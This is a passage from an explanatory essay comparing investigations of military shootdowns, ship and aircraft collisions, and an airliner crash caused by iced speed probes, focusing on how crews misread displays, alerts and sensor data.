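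The design of the displays better explains why the error went uncorrected than how it began. The large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers could not show a contact's current altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small console display, remember it and compare it with the next one. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the report, tried a mock-up of the consoles and suggested that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

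Other controls were also difficult to use under pressure. According to the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report, one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar before the captain turned the key. The requests failed because the air-defence officer had not completed the authorisation, and that officer kept pressing buttons that the computer did not accept.

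The display problem is the best supported explanation, because the reviewers could examine it on the equipment itself. The other explanations all depend on what one man saw or said in about 20 seconds, and more than one may be true. For example, stress could have made him more likely to confuse two columns of figures, and the missing height display then made it hard for his colleagues to notice the mistake.

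### The check that nobody made

The captain had reorganised his team for the Gulf. He seated his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him, gave him the added job of talking to headquarters by radio, and had a less experienced officer take over the air-defence console. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought in hindsight that this had removed a double check. In the last minute and 40 seconds, the trusted officer told the captain that the aircraft was descending, without looking at the display in front of him. His agreement added confidence but no new information, since he was relying on what others said. He later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

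The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. The captain had already let the contact pass the 20-mile point at which he had permission to engage, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. This suggests that contrary evidence could still influence him, which favours Crist's view.

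The captain counted the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility, but it was weak evidence. The briefing for ships entering the Gulf had warned that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military distress frequency. The ship also sent warnings on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the airliner's pilots were probably too busy talking to controllers to monitor it. The warnings gave course, speed and height but not the airliner's transponder code, and some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard those could reasonably have ignored them.

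The chairman defended the captain by arguing that an attacker might disguise itself by using a civil transponder mode or flying along an airway. That is possible, but it means that an aircraft behaving like an ordinary airliner could not rule out an attack, so the crew had to rely largely on their expectations. They had recently been warned of an attack, were in a gunfight, and remembered the USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit by mistake the year before.

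### How USS Sides read the same contact

The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, watched the same aircraft climb. Two of them noted its transponder code and judged it to be a commercial flight. They recalled telling the officer directing their ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. Another man described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

The captain of the Sides judged the contact to be no threat based on how far it would pass from his ship, the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. He had not identified it as an airliner. He noted its altitude of about 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline lists no message from the Sides giving its crew's view to the Vincennes.

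This comparison weakens any claim that the radar picture was too confusing to read. It is less useful for separating the effects of stress, workload and display design, because the two ships had different equipment and teams and were in different situations. Sides was not fighting gunboats or manoeuvring violently, and the aircraft was crossing its path rather than heading towards it.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

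On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, so a descending aircraft could meet them. The Patriot crew queried the contact by IFF and received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

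The board also found that the crew had trained to recognise generic threats but had little training in spotting false alarms. The battery was operating on its own, with poor links to headquarters, because some of its communications equipment had not arrived. The board thought that if the crew had waited briefly, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course. However, the label on the screen made waiting look dangerous.

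Ten days later a Patriot battery fired at a false track caused by radar interference, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in his book *Army of None* how an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", expecting to decide afterwards whether to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were available. By this account, the operators did not veto the launch because they did not realise it was about to happen.

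Army researchers, including Hawley, calculated that friendly-fire shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, or two out of eleven. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so few engagements, one fewer friendly-fire shootdown would have cut the rate to about 10%. But the figure still shows that how reliably such a system hits missiles is a poor measure of its safety.

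The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, said Patriot's design did not match the war it fought. Engineers had built the system for heavy missile attacks, where automatic fire saves time, but in Iraq it faced nine missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended better IFF, a shared picture of the airspace and more operator control over firing. Hawley and colleagues also wanted the Army to rethink the operators' role and to train crews until they could recognise when the software was wrong.

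### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit the first jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The strike group had attacked the Houthi movement in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

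Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misread good data, the Gettysburg's crew had poor data and did not know it. Marine Corps Times describes weeks of trouble with Link 16, the network the ships and aircraft used to share their positions. It failed completely for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shooting. IFF had also been unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several kinds of fault, including old IFF data that stayed on the screen and replies that the system did not match with tracks from other sensors. The watch team did not know that IFF was down.

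That ignorance matters because a missing IFF reply is evidence of hostility only when the system is working. For example, if a working system got replies from 95% of friendly aircraft and no hostile ones, a missing reply would multiply the odds that an aircraft was hostile by 20. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both Link 16 and IFF were working, along with distractions on the watch.

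The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, and some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets returned. The two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Because the crew thought no friendly aircraft were still in the air, they had few innocent explanations for an unknown contact, and they mistook the jets for cruise missiles.

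Other sensors were little help. According to TWZ, the cruiser Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, so its crew had little experience of how the carrier's aircraft normally returned.

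The two launches came about a minute apart. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed missile was now marked as friendly, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." People on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, Marine Corps Times reports. Only an order within about the first minute could have prevented the second launch. After that, the delay mainly endangered a third F/A-18, which the cruiser had targeted but not fired on.

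The Navy published its findings in December 2025. It held the captain responsible and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but accepted that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. It had relieved him in January 2025. Officials said the four mishaps during the Truman's deployment were preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

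### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15Es crashed in Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. In a statement reproduced in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait accepted responsibility. The term "air defences" leaves open who fired and with what.

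The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with early reports, attributed all three losses to one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who fired three missiles. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) repeats this account and adds that Central Command would not discuss whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not confirm the Journal's account. The damage visible in videos of one falling jet is consistent with a small missile fired from behind, according to outside analysis rather than an official finding.

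Investigators were reportedly checking whether the F-15Es' identification equipment worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew their routes, and whether the two forces could talk to each other. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* also mentions possible interference from the many radars and jammers in the area. The early reports do not show which of these problems occurred, and each would need a different remedy.

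The Journal reported that an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait shortly before the shootdown. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that the US Army later concluded that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. A shot at friendly aircraft after a missed attack is consistent with a lowered decision threshold. The Journal's source described the Kuwaiti forces as on edge, but no published evidence shows what the pilot saw or thought.

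Later reports have added little. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in September 2026. The listing confirms that the jets were lost to friendly fire but does not explain why. The Army's findings on the drone, which the press obtained in December, concern a separate event. Neither government appears to have published an explanation of the shootdown.

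### How far such investigations can be trusted

Once investigators know that a contact was an airliner, its steady climb stands out to them, but the crew had dozens of other details competing for their attention. One remedy is to judge people by what they believed at the time. The reviewers of the Vincennes case did this and found the captain's decision reasonable given what his team had told him. The Gettysburg investigators instead measured the decision of that ship's captain against "the totality of information available" to him and found it wrong. Because the Navy used different standards, the opposite verdicts do not show that one captain behaved better than the other.

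Investigations also start from failures. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those were airliners. Controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. Nearly all airliners evidently passed without trouble, but nobody counted how often a crew mislabelled one and then corrected the mistake, or how often a contact labelled an F-14 was one. Other crews may have been just as tired and frightened and still read their displays correctly. Nobody investigated those crews, so we cannot tell from the shootdowns how much stress raises the risk of error.

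Patriot's error rate also depends on the denominator. Two mistaken shootdowns in eleven engagements is 18%, which measures how often a shot was wrong. Two in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which roughly measures the danger to a pilot on a given flight, although many of those flights never came near a battery. Neither figure measures how often the software misclassified an aircraft, because operators may have caught some mistakes before anyone fired.

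Fogarty's inquiry was thorough but had gaps. His team could not determine what the captain and his two senior officers had called up on their own displays. Iran did not provide the flight recorder or wreckage, so the inquiry could not establish what the pilots had heard. Several witnesses remembered a Mode III code that is not on the tapes, which shows the risk of relying on testimony where no recording exists.

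The investigating body may also have interests to protect. Fogarty was a senior officer on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for US operations in the Gulf, and his report went first to its commander. The inquiry held that Iran shared responsibility, and the chairman assigned it most of the blame. In the Gettysburg case, the summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion as causes. It does not mention the IFF faults, although officials told reporters that the problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis defects.

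Findings that embarrass the investigators' own side deserve more trust than findings that clear it. The US military had little to gain from showing that its crew had reported a climbing airliner as descending. The British board could have blamed only the American battery for shooting down the Tornado, but it also reported that the aircraft's own IFF was probably faulty.

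## Investigations of collisions between ships and between aircraft

In the shootdowns, crews mistook harmless aircraft for attackers. Before collisions, watch officers and pilots usually make the opposite mistake, taking a dangerous contact for a harmless one. This mistake is easy to make because most lights near an oil terminal belong to stationary objects, and nearly all the traffic around an airport passes safely. Investigators often have recorded tracks for both vessels or aircraft, so they can sometimes work out the last moment when someone could have corrected the error.

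### A tanker among the terminal's lights

Shortly before four in the morning on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad was heading south at 17 knots (31 km/h) through the Hjeltefjord, north of Bergen. The oil tanker Sola TS had just left the Sture Terminal on the western shore and was turning north. The night was clear. The ships collided at 04:01:15, injuring seven of the 137 people on the frigate, which later sank.

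The frigate's crew misread the bright light coming from the tanker. The tanker had its navigation lights on, but it also had some floodlights on because sailors were still securing equipment on deck. According to the Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019), the floodlights made the navigation lights hard to see, and nobody on the frigate's bridge reported seeing them. One lookout thought the light came from a quay, and another crew member thought it was a platform.

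In April 2019 the investigators repeated the passage at night with the same tanker and a sister ship of the frigate. At first the tanker's lights looked like an extension of the terminal's, and the tanker left the quay so slowly that the observers could not see it move. Once it had turned north, its yellow deck lights stood out from the terminal's, but they dazzled the observers and hid the hull, which made the distance hard to judge. The tanker's bearing changed by only about two degrees in seven or eight minutes, as expected on a near-collision course. Through binoculars the observers could make out its sidelights, especially if they knew what to look for. The frigate's crew had not known what to look for, so the observers probably noticed more than the crew could have.

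The tanker's operator, Tsakos Columbia Shipmanagement, also took part in a reconstruction and concluded that the ship was clearly identifiable and that its deck lights had not contributed to the collision. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it may be right that someone searching for a ship would have found one. The lights may still have misled a crew that had stopped searching, as the investigators concluded.

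### A belief handed over with the watch

Radar and AIS could have corrected the first impression. The frigate's officers of the watch, who were responsible for its navigation, changed over between 03:45 and 03:53, as the tanker was leaving. They stood at the radar and discussed whether the bright object was a quay, a fish farm or a platform. They did not decide which it was, but both were sure it was stationary.

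One reason was that the tanker's AIS symbol had no speed vector, the line that shows which way a contact is moving and how fast. However, the frigate's system showed no vector for any vessel, moving or not, until somebody chose to track it.

At some point the outgoing officer had selected the symbol and read the name "Sola TS". The relieving officer did not remember hearing the name, and recalled only a blue mark that seemed to represent a fixed installation. The new watch therefore began with the belief that the object was stationary, but without the name, the one detail that might have cast doubt on it. The officers' agreement added little evidence, because both relied on the same lights and display.

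The frigate's navigation system was set to warn only of contacts that an operator had chosen to track, because warnings about every contact would have been a nuisance so close to shore. The officers saw no need to track what they believed was a stationary object, so no alarm sounded for it. They did track three northbound ships on the port side, and between 03:56 and 03:59 the crew acknowledged five alarms about ships on that side. The Accident Investigation Board Norway thinks these alarms helped keep the crew's attention on ships that the officer already had under control.

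The bridge team had other chances to notice the mistake. The tanker's pilot announced its departure by radio at 03:45, on a channel the frigate was monitoring, but nobody on the bridge registered the message. The officers had just begun their handover. The starboard lookout's position was empty from 03:41 to 03:59 while members of the watch took turns to eat, and two trainees were practising fixing the ship's position by eye. The helmsman realised that the lights belonged to a vessel, but assumed that everyone else knew and that it would pass safely.

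The relieving officer had been qualified for only eight months, and the investigators believe that a more experienced officer would have been better able to recognise a departing tanker. The helmsman, who was a conscript and not a navigator, does not fit this explanation. The investigators suggest that he or she may have looked up when the ship was easier to recognise. They had no recording of conversations on the frigate's bridge, so this part of the account relies heavily on interviews.

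### The last minute in the Hjeltefjord

The tanker's pilot saw the frigate approaching but could not tell which ship it was, because the frigate was receiving AIS signals without transmitting its own. The local traffic centre did not know either. The frigate had phoned the centre at 02:38 to say it was coming, but the operator had not plotted the ship on the radar and took about a minute and a half to remember the call.

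Meanwhile, the frigate's officer noticed that the bright object was closer to the frigate's course than expected. The radar showed a gap of water between the object and the shore, which the investigators estimated at about 950 metres. The officer assumed that the gap had become visible because the frigate was nearer to the terminal, and ordered a small turn to port to pass the object at a greater distance.

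| Seconds before collision | Distance between ships | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 2,720 m | The pilot asks for the frigate's AIS data, but there is none |
| 133 | 1,510 m | The pilot asks the tanker's master to signal with a lamp |
| 105 | | The frigate begins to turn to port |
| 79 | 875 m | The pilot calls the frigate by name |
| 68 | 750 m | Last chance for the frigate to avoid the collision by an emergency stop |
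| 67 | | The pilot tells the frigate to turn to starboard |
| 48 | 500 m | The frigate's officer promises to turn later |
| 38 | 375 m | Last chance to avoid the collision by turning hard to starboard |
| 31 | | The traffic centre tells the frigate to do something |

When the officer confirmed that the frigate was the ship approaching, the pilot said, "You must turn to starboard immediately." The officer declined, saying that this would take the frigate too close to something, though the word is unclear on the recording. The pilot repeated the request. The officer then offered to turn "a few degrees to starboard" after passing "the platform on our starboard side", which was actually the ship that was calling.

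The officer thought one of the three northbound ships was asking for more room. The pilot said nothing that ruled this out. The pilot gave the tanker's name, which the officer did not recognise, but not its position. The radio handset was also about 1.5 metres from the radar display, so the officer had to step away from it to answer.

When the pilot first told the frigate to turn, it had 29 seconds left to avoid the collision with a hard turn. By the time of the officer's last reply, it had ten seconds. These times come from a simulation in which the ships miss each other by 25 metres at most, so in practice the frigate probably had to start turning earlier. Telling the officer that the lights to starboard were a moving tanker might have been more useful than a second order to turn, because the officer had a reason to refuse the order.

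The evidence on fatigue is weak. The investigators thought that the officer and an assistant might have been somewhat affected, mainly because of the hour. But nobody had reported a problem, and the Navy did not systematically log rest hours, so the investigators could not estimate the effect. They were more confident about AIS, and the Accident Investigation Board Norway says in its recommendations that the traffic centre would very probably have seen the frigate's details if the frigate had used its encrypted AIS mode.

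### USS Fitzgerald and ACX Crystal

Early on 17 June 2017, the US destroyer Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan, and seven American sailors died. The misleading cue was a predicted passing distance. According to the Navy's public report of November 2017, the officer in charge of the bridge plotted a vessel "thought to be" the Crystal about 13 minutes before the collision and calculated that it would pass 1,500 yards (1.4 km) away. The Navy's wording does not make clear whether the officer had plotted the wrong ship.

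Three minutes later a junior officer saw the Crystal and reported that its course would cross the destroyer's. At 01:22, about eight minutes before the collision, the junior officer recommended slowing down. The officer in charge replied that this would complicate the picture of the surrounding traffic.

That was probably the last easy opportunity to correct the error. If the destroyer had slowed from about 20 knots to 15, it would have covered roughly a kilometre less in eight minutes, allowing for the time it took to slow down, and the Crystal would have passed well ahead. The officer in charge instead waited until 01:27, ordered a turn to starboard, cancelled it within a minute, and then ordered more speed and a turn to port. The helmsman did not carry out these orders, and a more senior sailor had to take the helm.

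The Navy found that sailors had not adjusted the radars properly and that supervisors had not used AIS. A poorly adjusted radar can show clutter or lose real echoes, and the crew gets no predicted passing distance for contacts it does not see or track. The lookouts were watching only the port side, while the ships that posed a danger were to starboard. Sailors in the ship's combat information centre were responsible for compiling a picture of nearby traffic, but they and the bridge team communicated poorly. The NTSB's 2020 report named this poor communication as a contributing factor. It also criticised the Crystal's watch officer for detecting the destroyer late and doing too little once it was unclear what the destroyer would do.

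Both reports gave fatigue more weight than the Norwegian investigators did. The Navy concluded that the ship's leaders had allowed a demanding schedule to tire the crew and had not assessed the risk. The NTSB listed the Navy's poor oversight of fatigue as a contributing factor. Neither report could show what a rested crew would have done with the same badly adjusted radars and gaps in training.

### Five airplanes and a lost word

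On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River past Washington National Airport. The pilot was taking an annual test with night-vision goggles, while an instructor handled the radio and looked for traffic. American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was approaching from the south to land on runway 1. The tower controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which took the jet across the helicopter's route. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board.

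About two minutes earlier, the controller had told the helicopter crew that a jet just south of the Wilson Bridge was "circling" to runway 33. Because of poor radio reception, the crew heard only that it was "for runway 33". The instructor could have worked out the jet's path from the runway number, but only 5–7% of the airplanes arriving from the south had used that runway in the previous year. Some pilots in his brigade had never encountered an airplane landing on it while flying this route.

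The instructor replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which one pilot takes responsibility for seeing and avoiding another aircraft, with no minimum distance between them. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically.

Homendy, whose testimony reproduces the NTSB's full analysis, explains why the instructor probably had the wrong airplane in mind. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in darkness, about 3, 7.5, 11, 15 and 20 miles away. Flight 5342 was the second closest. From the helicopter, they looked like points of light in a tight cluster near the horizon, and the brightest was not necessarily the nearest. When investigators looked at similar traffic through night-vision goggles from a nearby rooftop, they found it hard to tell which airplane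 was closest to the bridge.

The NTSB does not say exactly which airplane the instructor meant, but it believes he was thinking of the traffic for runway 1. The best evidence is that, six seconds before the collision, he told the pilot to come left and added, "I think that's why he's asking". Moving left would have taken the helicopter away from airplanes approaching runway 1, but it took the helicopter towards flight 5342.

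He also may not have picked out any particular airplane when he first replied. He answered very quickly and never pointed the jet out to the pilot, although the two had discussed other traffic at length earlier in the flight. Another Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it. The NTSB thinks the accident instructor had probably developed the same habit. He may have replied automatically and only later assumed that the jet was one of the airplanes ahead.

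The controller could not tell from the radio reply which of these possibilities was true. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) points out that a controller could overestimate what the helicopter crew had seen and so underestimate how much help they needed.

The crew was probably also wrong about the helicopter's height. The NTSB thinks the altimeter read about 100 feet too low, which would have made the crew believe they were under the route's 200-foot limit. But even a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33.

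### The limits of visual separation

Even a pilot who has identified the right aircraft may lose sight of it. During the last 30 seconds, flight 5342 was outside the field of view of the instructor's goggles when he looked straight ahead. To see it, he would have had to turn his head left and search against the city lights, where it appeared to move little because its bearing was constant.

Homendy cites modelling, based on flight tests, of two aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight. The chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before the collision, slightly less than the 12.5 seconds that the FAA says a pilot needs. The NTSB argues that telling pilots to look harder cannot overcome these limits.

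Controllers and helicopter crews nevertheless relied on visual separation because it kept traffic moving and almost always worked. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on the two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of an airplane 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Near misses that end safely can make a risky procedure seem reliable. Records of them also helped correct the selection problem that affected the shootdown inquiries, because the NTSB could show that dangerous encounters were common instead of relying on one accident.

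### A question in place of a warning

The tower's conflict alert went off about 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and about six seconds later he asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight. Under FAA rules he should have issued a safety alert, which gives the position of the other aircraft and, if possible, an action to take "immediately".

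The instructor could truthfully answer yes while looking at the wrong airplane. According to Homendy, he would have known where to look if he had been given a direction such as "ten o'clock". The controller then told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had an aircraft in sight. As in the Hjeltefjord, the caller knew where the danger was but did not say where.

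The NTSB thinks the controller asked a question because it took less mental effort than composing a safety alert. He was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and the number of aircraft on his frequency had risen to 12 about 90 seconds before the collision. Earlier that evening, he had felt "a little overwhelmed" when handling 10. He and the flight crews exchanged 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes before the collision.

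The controller never warned the jet's crew. Helicopters transmitted on a separate frequency, so each crew could hear the controller but not the other crew. If the jet's pilots were listening, they heard him tell the helicopter to pass behind a jet like theirs, which would have been reassuring. Their collision-avoidance system announced nearby traffic 19 seconds before impact, but the airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre in response to that announcement alone. Below 900 feet, the system suppresses the stronger advisory that tells pilots to climb or descend. The jet's pilots reacted about one second before the collision.

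Twenty seconds gave the pilots little time for another visual search, but it was probably enough to follow an order to climb or turn, because an order would have let them skip most of the steps in the FAA's estimate. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision.

### Why a common alert loses its force

The tower's system uses three algorithms to detect possible conflicts. Some use the aircraft's predicted paths, and others use their current positions. All three trigger the same sound and flashing letters, and the controller must work out how serious each conflict is. In the half hour before the collision, the alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions.

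Homendy cites a 2007 study of 607 such alerts at 22 air traffic facilities. Controllers at airport facilities made no response to 44% of them. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert sounded. The researchers estimated that 81–87% of alerts were nuisances. From the alert alone, a controller can tell that two aircraft may be close, but not whether they need immediate action. Checking each alert takes attention from other traffic, and experiments on false alarms suggest that people respond less readily to alarms that are often wrong.

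Suppose that 15 of every 100 alerts require action. If the system could put 20 of the 100 into a "severe" group that included 12 of those 15, a severe alert would be right 60% of the time, and only about 4% of the remaining alerts would need action. The system would have detected nothing new, but the controller would know which alerts to deal with first. However, three real conflicts would carry the weaker label.

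Grading alerts helps only if the system can distinguish severe conflicts from mild ones. An FAA manager testified that the software could use different colours or sounds depending on which algorithm had triggered the alert. Whether that would separate dangerous conflicts from harmless ones at a busy airport still needs testing.

It is also unclear how much the frequency of alerts affected this controller. Wilson calls desensitisation "a concern", but the controller responded within about six seconds, after finishing another exchange. A graded alert might have prompted him to give an order instead of asking a question, though there is no way to tell from the recordings.

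### Fatigue and time on position

The NTSB found that fatigue was unlikely for the crews of both aircraft. It concluded the same about the controllers and their supervisor, based on how long they had been awake and their opportunities to sleep. However, the supervisor had been working for more than four hours, over two of them in the supervisor's position. The NTSB concluded that this long time on position and complacency had probably reduced his alertness.

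The two findings are compatible, because a person who has slept enough can still lose alertness during a long watch. The supervisor said the tower had handled only one helicopter at a time, although the controller had handled five at once earlier in the evening. He also did not recall hearing the conflict alert. The NTSB supports its conclusion with research on long periods of simulated air traffic control, but nobody measured the supervisor's alertness that night. His lapses could also have come from complacency or confidence in a procedure that had worked for years.

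The controllers' union agreement limits how long controllers normally work without a break, but it does not cover supervisors. The NTSB recommended that the FAA set time limits for supervisors too.

### The NTSB's proposed remedies

Besides graded conflict alerts, the NTSB recommended training controllers on when not to rely on visual separation. It also wanted controllers to practise spotting and managing threats in realistic scenarios, and supervisors to have a tool for judging when the workload was becoming risky. Enough staff were available that evening to split the controller's job between two people, but the supervisor did not see the need. A tool that counted aircraft might have made the rising workload easier to notice.

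If helicopters and airplanes shared a frequency, each crew would hear more about the other's plans, but more people would be using the same channel and might block each other's transmissions. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study a shared frequency and to introduce equipment that detects blocked transmissions. That equipment might have shown that the instruction to pass behind the jet had not got through.

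Changing the routes is a more reliable remedy because it does not depend on a pilot identifying the right light. In March 2025, after an urgent NTSB recommendation, the FAA removed the section of the helicopter route that passed under the approach to runway 33. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to ensure that helicopter routes elsewhere are vertically separated from the paths of arriving and departing airplanes.

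## Investigations of accidents that began with false sensor data

The crews of the Vincennes and the Helge Ingstad misread largely accurate data. In the four accidents below, the data were wrong before anyone interpreted them, so they could mislead even a careful crew. Flight recorders let investigators trace the error from sensor to cockpit in the three airliner crashes. Outsiders studying the shootdown of Flight PS752 depend on what Iran has published.

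| Accident | False value | Effect on the automation | What the crew faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, 2009 | Airspeed far too low, for up to a minute | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected | Many messages, none of which named the airspeed fault |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Left angle-of-attack reading about 20° above the right | Repeated nose-down trim | A false stall warning, and speeds and heights that disagreed |
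| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | Left angle-of-attack reading up to 59° above the right | Repeated nose-down trim | Much the same |
| PS752, 2020 | By Iran's account, directions wrong by more than 100° | The display showed a false course | An airliner that seemed to be approaching Tehran |

### Ice in the speed probes

An airliner's computers calculate airspeed from the difference between two pressures. A forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and sensors on the fuselage measure the static pressure of the surrounding air. A smaller difference means a lower speed. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris met ice crystals in cloud at 35,000 feet. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, concludes that the crystals probably blocked the probes.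 All 228 people on board died less than four and a half minutes later.

A blocked probe affects altitude and wind readings as well as airspeed. In one of the BEA's examples, an A330 is flying at Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind when ice reduces the measured Mach number to 0.3. The indicated airspeed falls from 272 to 97 knots and the altimeter reads about 300 feet too low. The computer calculates the wind by comparing the false airspeed with an accurate ground speed, so it reports a 249-knot tailwind instead of the headwind.

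The A330 has three airspeed probes, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both. They also react if the speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This method works well when only one probe is faulty, but all three of Flight 447's probes were in the same cloud and could fail together.

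At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The flight controls changed to "alternate law", a mode without the protection that normally prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft. The computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but the warning screen listed only the consequences, and new messages quickly replaced old ones.

The captain was resting, so two copilots were at the controls. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the one monitoring the instruments said, "we've lost the speeds". But neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives pitch and thrust settings that are safe without a speed reading. Both had practised it in a simulator, though never at high altitude.

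The other copilot, who was flying, pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute while losing speed. The false drop in height may have encouraged him to climb, but it was far too small to justify such a steep climb. The BEA suggests he may have had trouble with the changed controls, because the aircraft now needed active steering to keep its wings level but almost no input to hold its height.

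The flight director, which displays crossbars that a pilot follows to stay on the intended path, then made the climb look correct. The bars disappeared when the speeds disagreed and returned in a different mode when two of them matched again. According to the BEA's reconstruction, from 02:10:26 the bars indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing, so they directed the pilot to continue his mistaken climb. The BEA thinks he probably tried to follow the bars, and that their return made them more believable.

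### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes so large that the wing loses much of its lift. The pilot must lower the nose to recover.

| Time | Condition of the aircraft | What the crew saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Level at 35,000 ft | The autopilot disconnects and the displayed speed collapses |
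| 02:10:36 | Climbing through about 37,000 ft | The left speed display is correct again |
| 02:10:51 | Close to a stall | The stall warning starts and lasts 54 seconds |
| About 02:11:45 | Stalled, falling at about 10,000 ft per minute | The warning stops |
| After 02:12:17 | Still stalled, with the nose coming down | The warning starts again |
| 02:14:28 | Hits the sea | |

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and was accurate, yet neither copilot mentioned it. It had sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it seem unreliable. The stall marker had disappeared from the speed display, so nothing on the display confirmed the sound. The aircraft was also shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but the copilots' training had associated shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall. The flying pilot reduced thrust four seconds before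 the warning and later tried to extend the speedbrakes, which suggests he feared flying too fast.

The warning then stopped because the software treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, and without a valid angle the computers cannot issue a stall warning. This rule prevents false alarms, but Flight 447 was falling so steeply with its nose up that the speed probes, by then free of ice, measured less than 60 knots.

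When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the angle readings became valid and the warning sounded again. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

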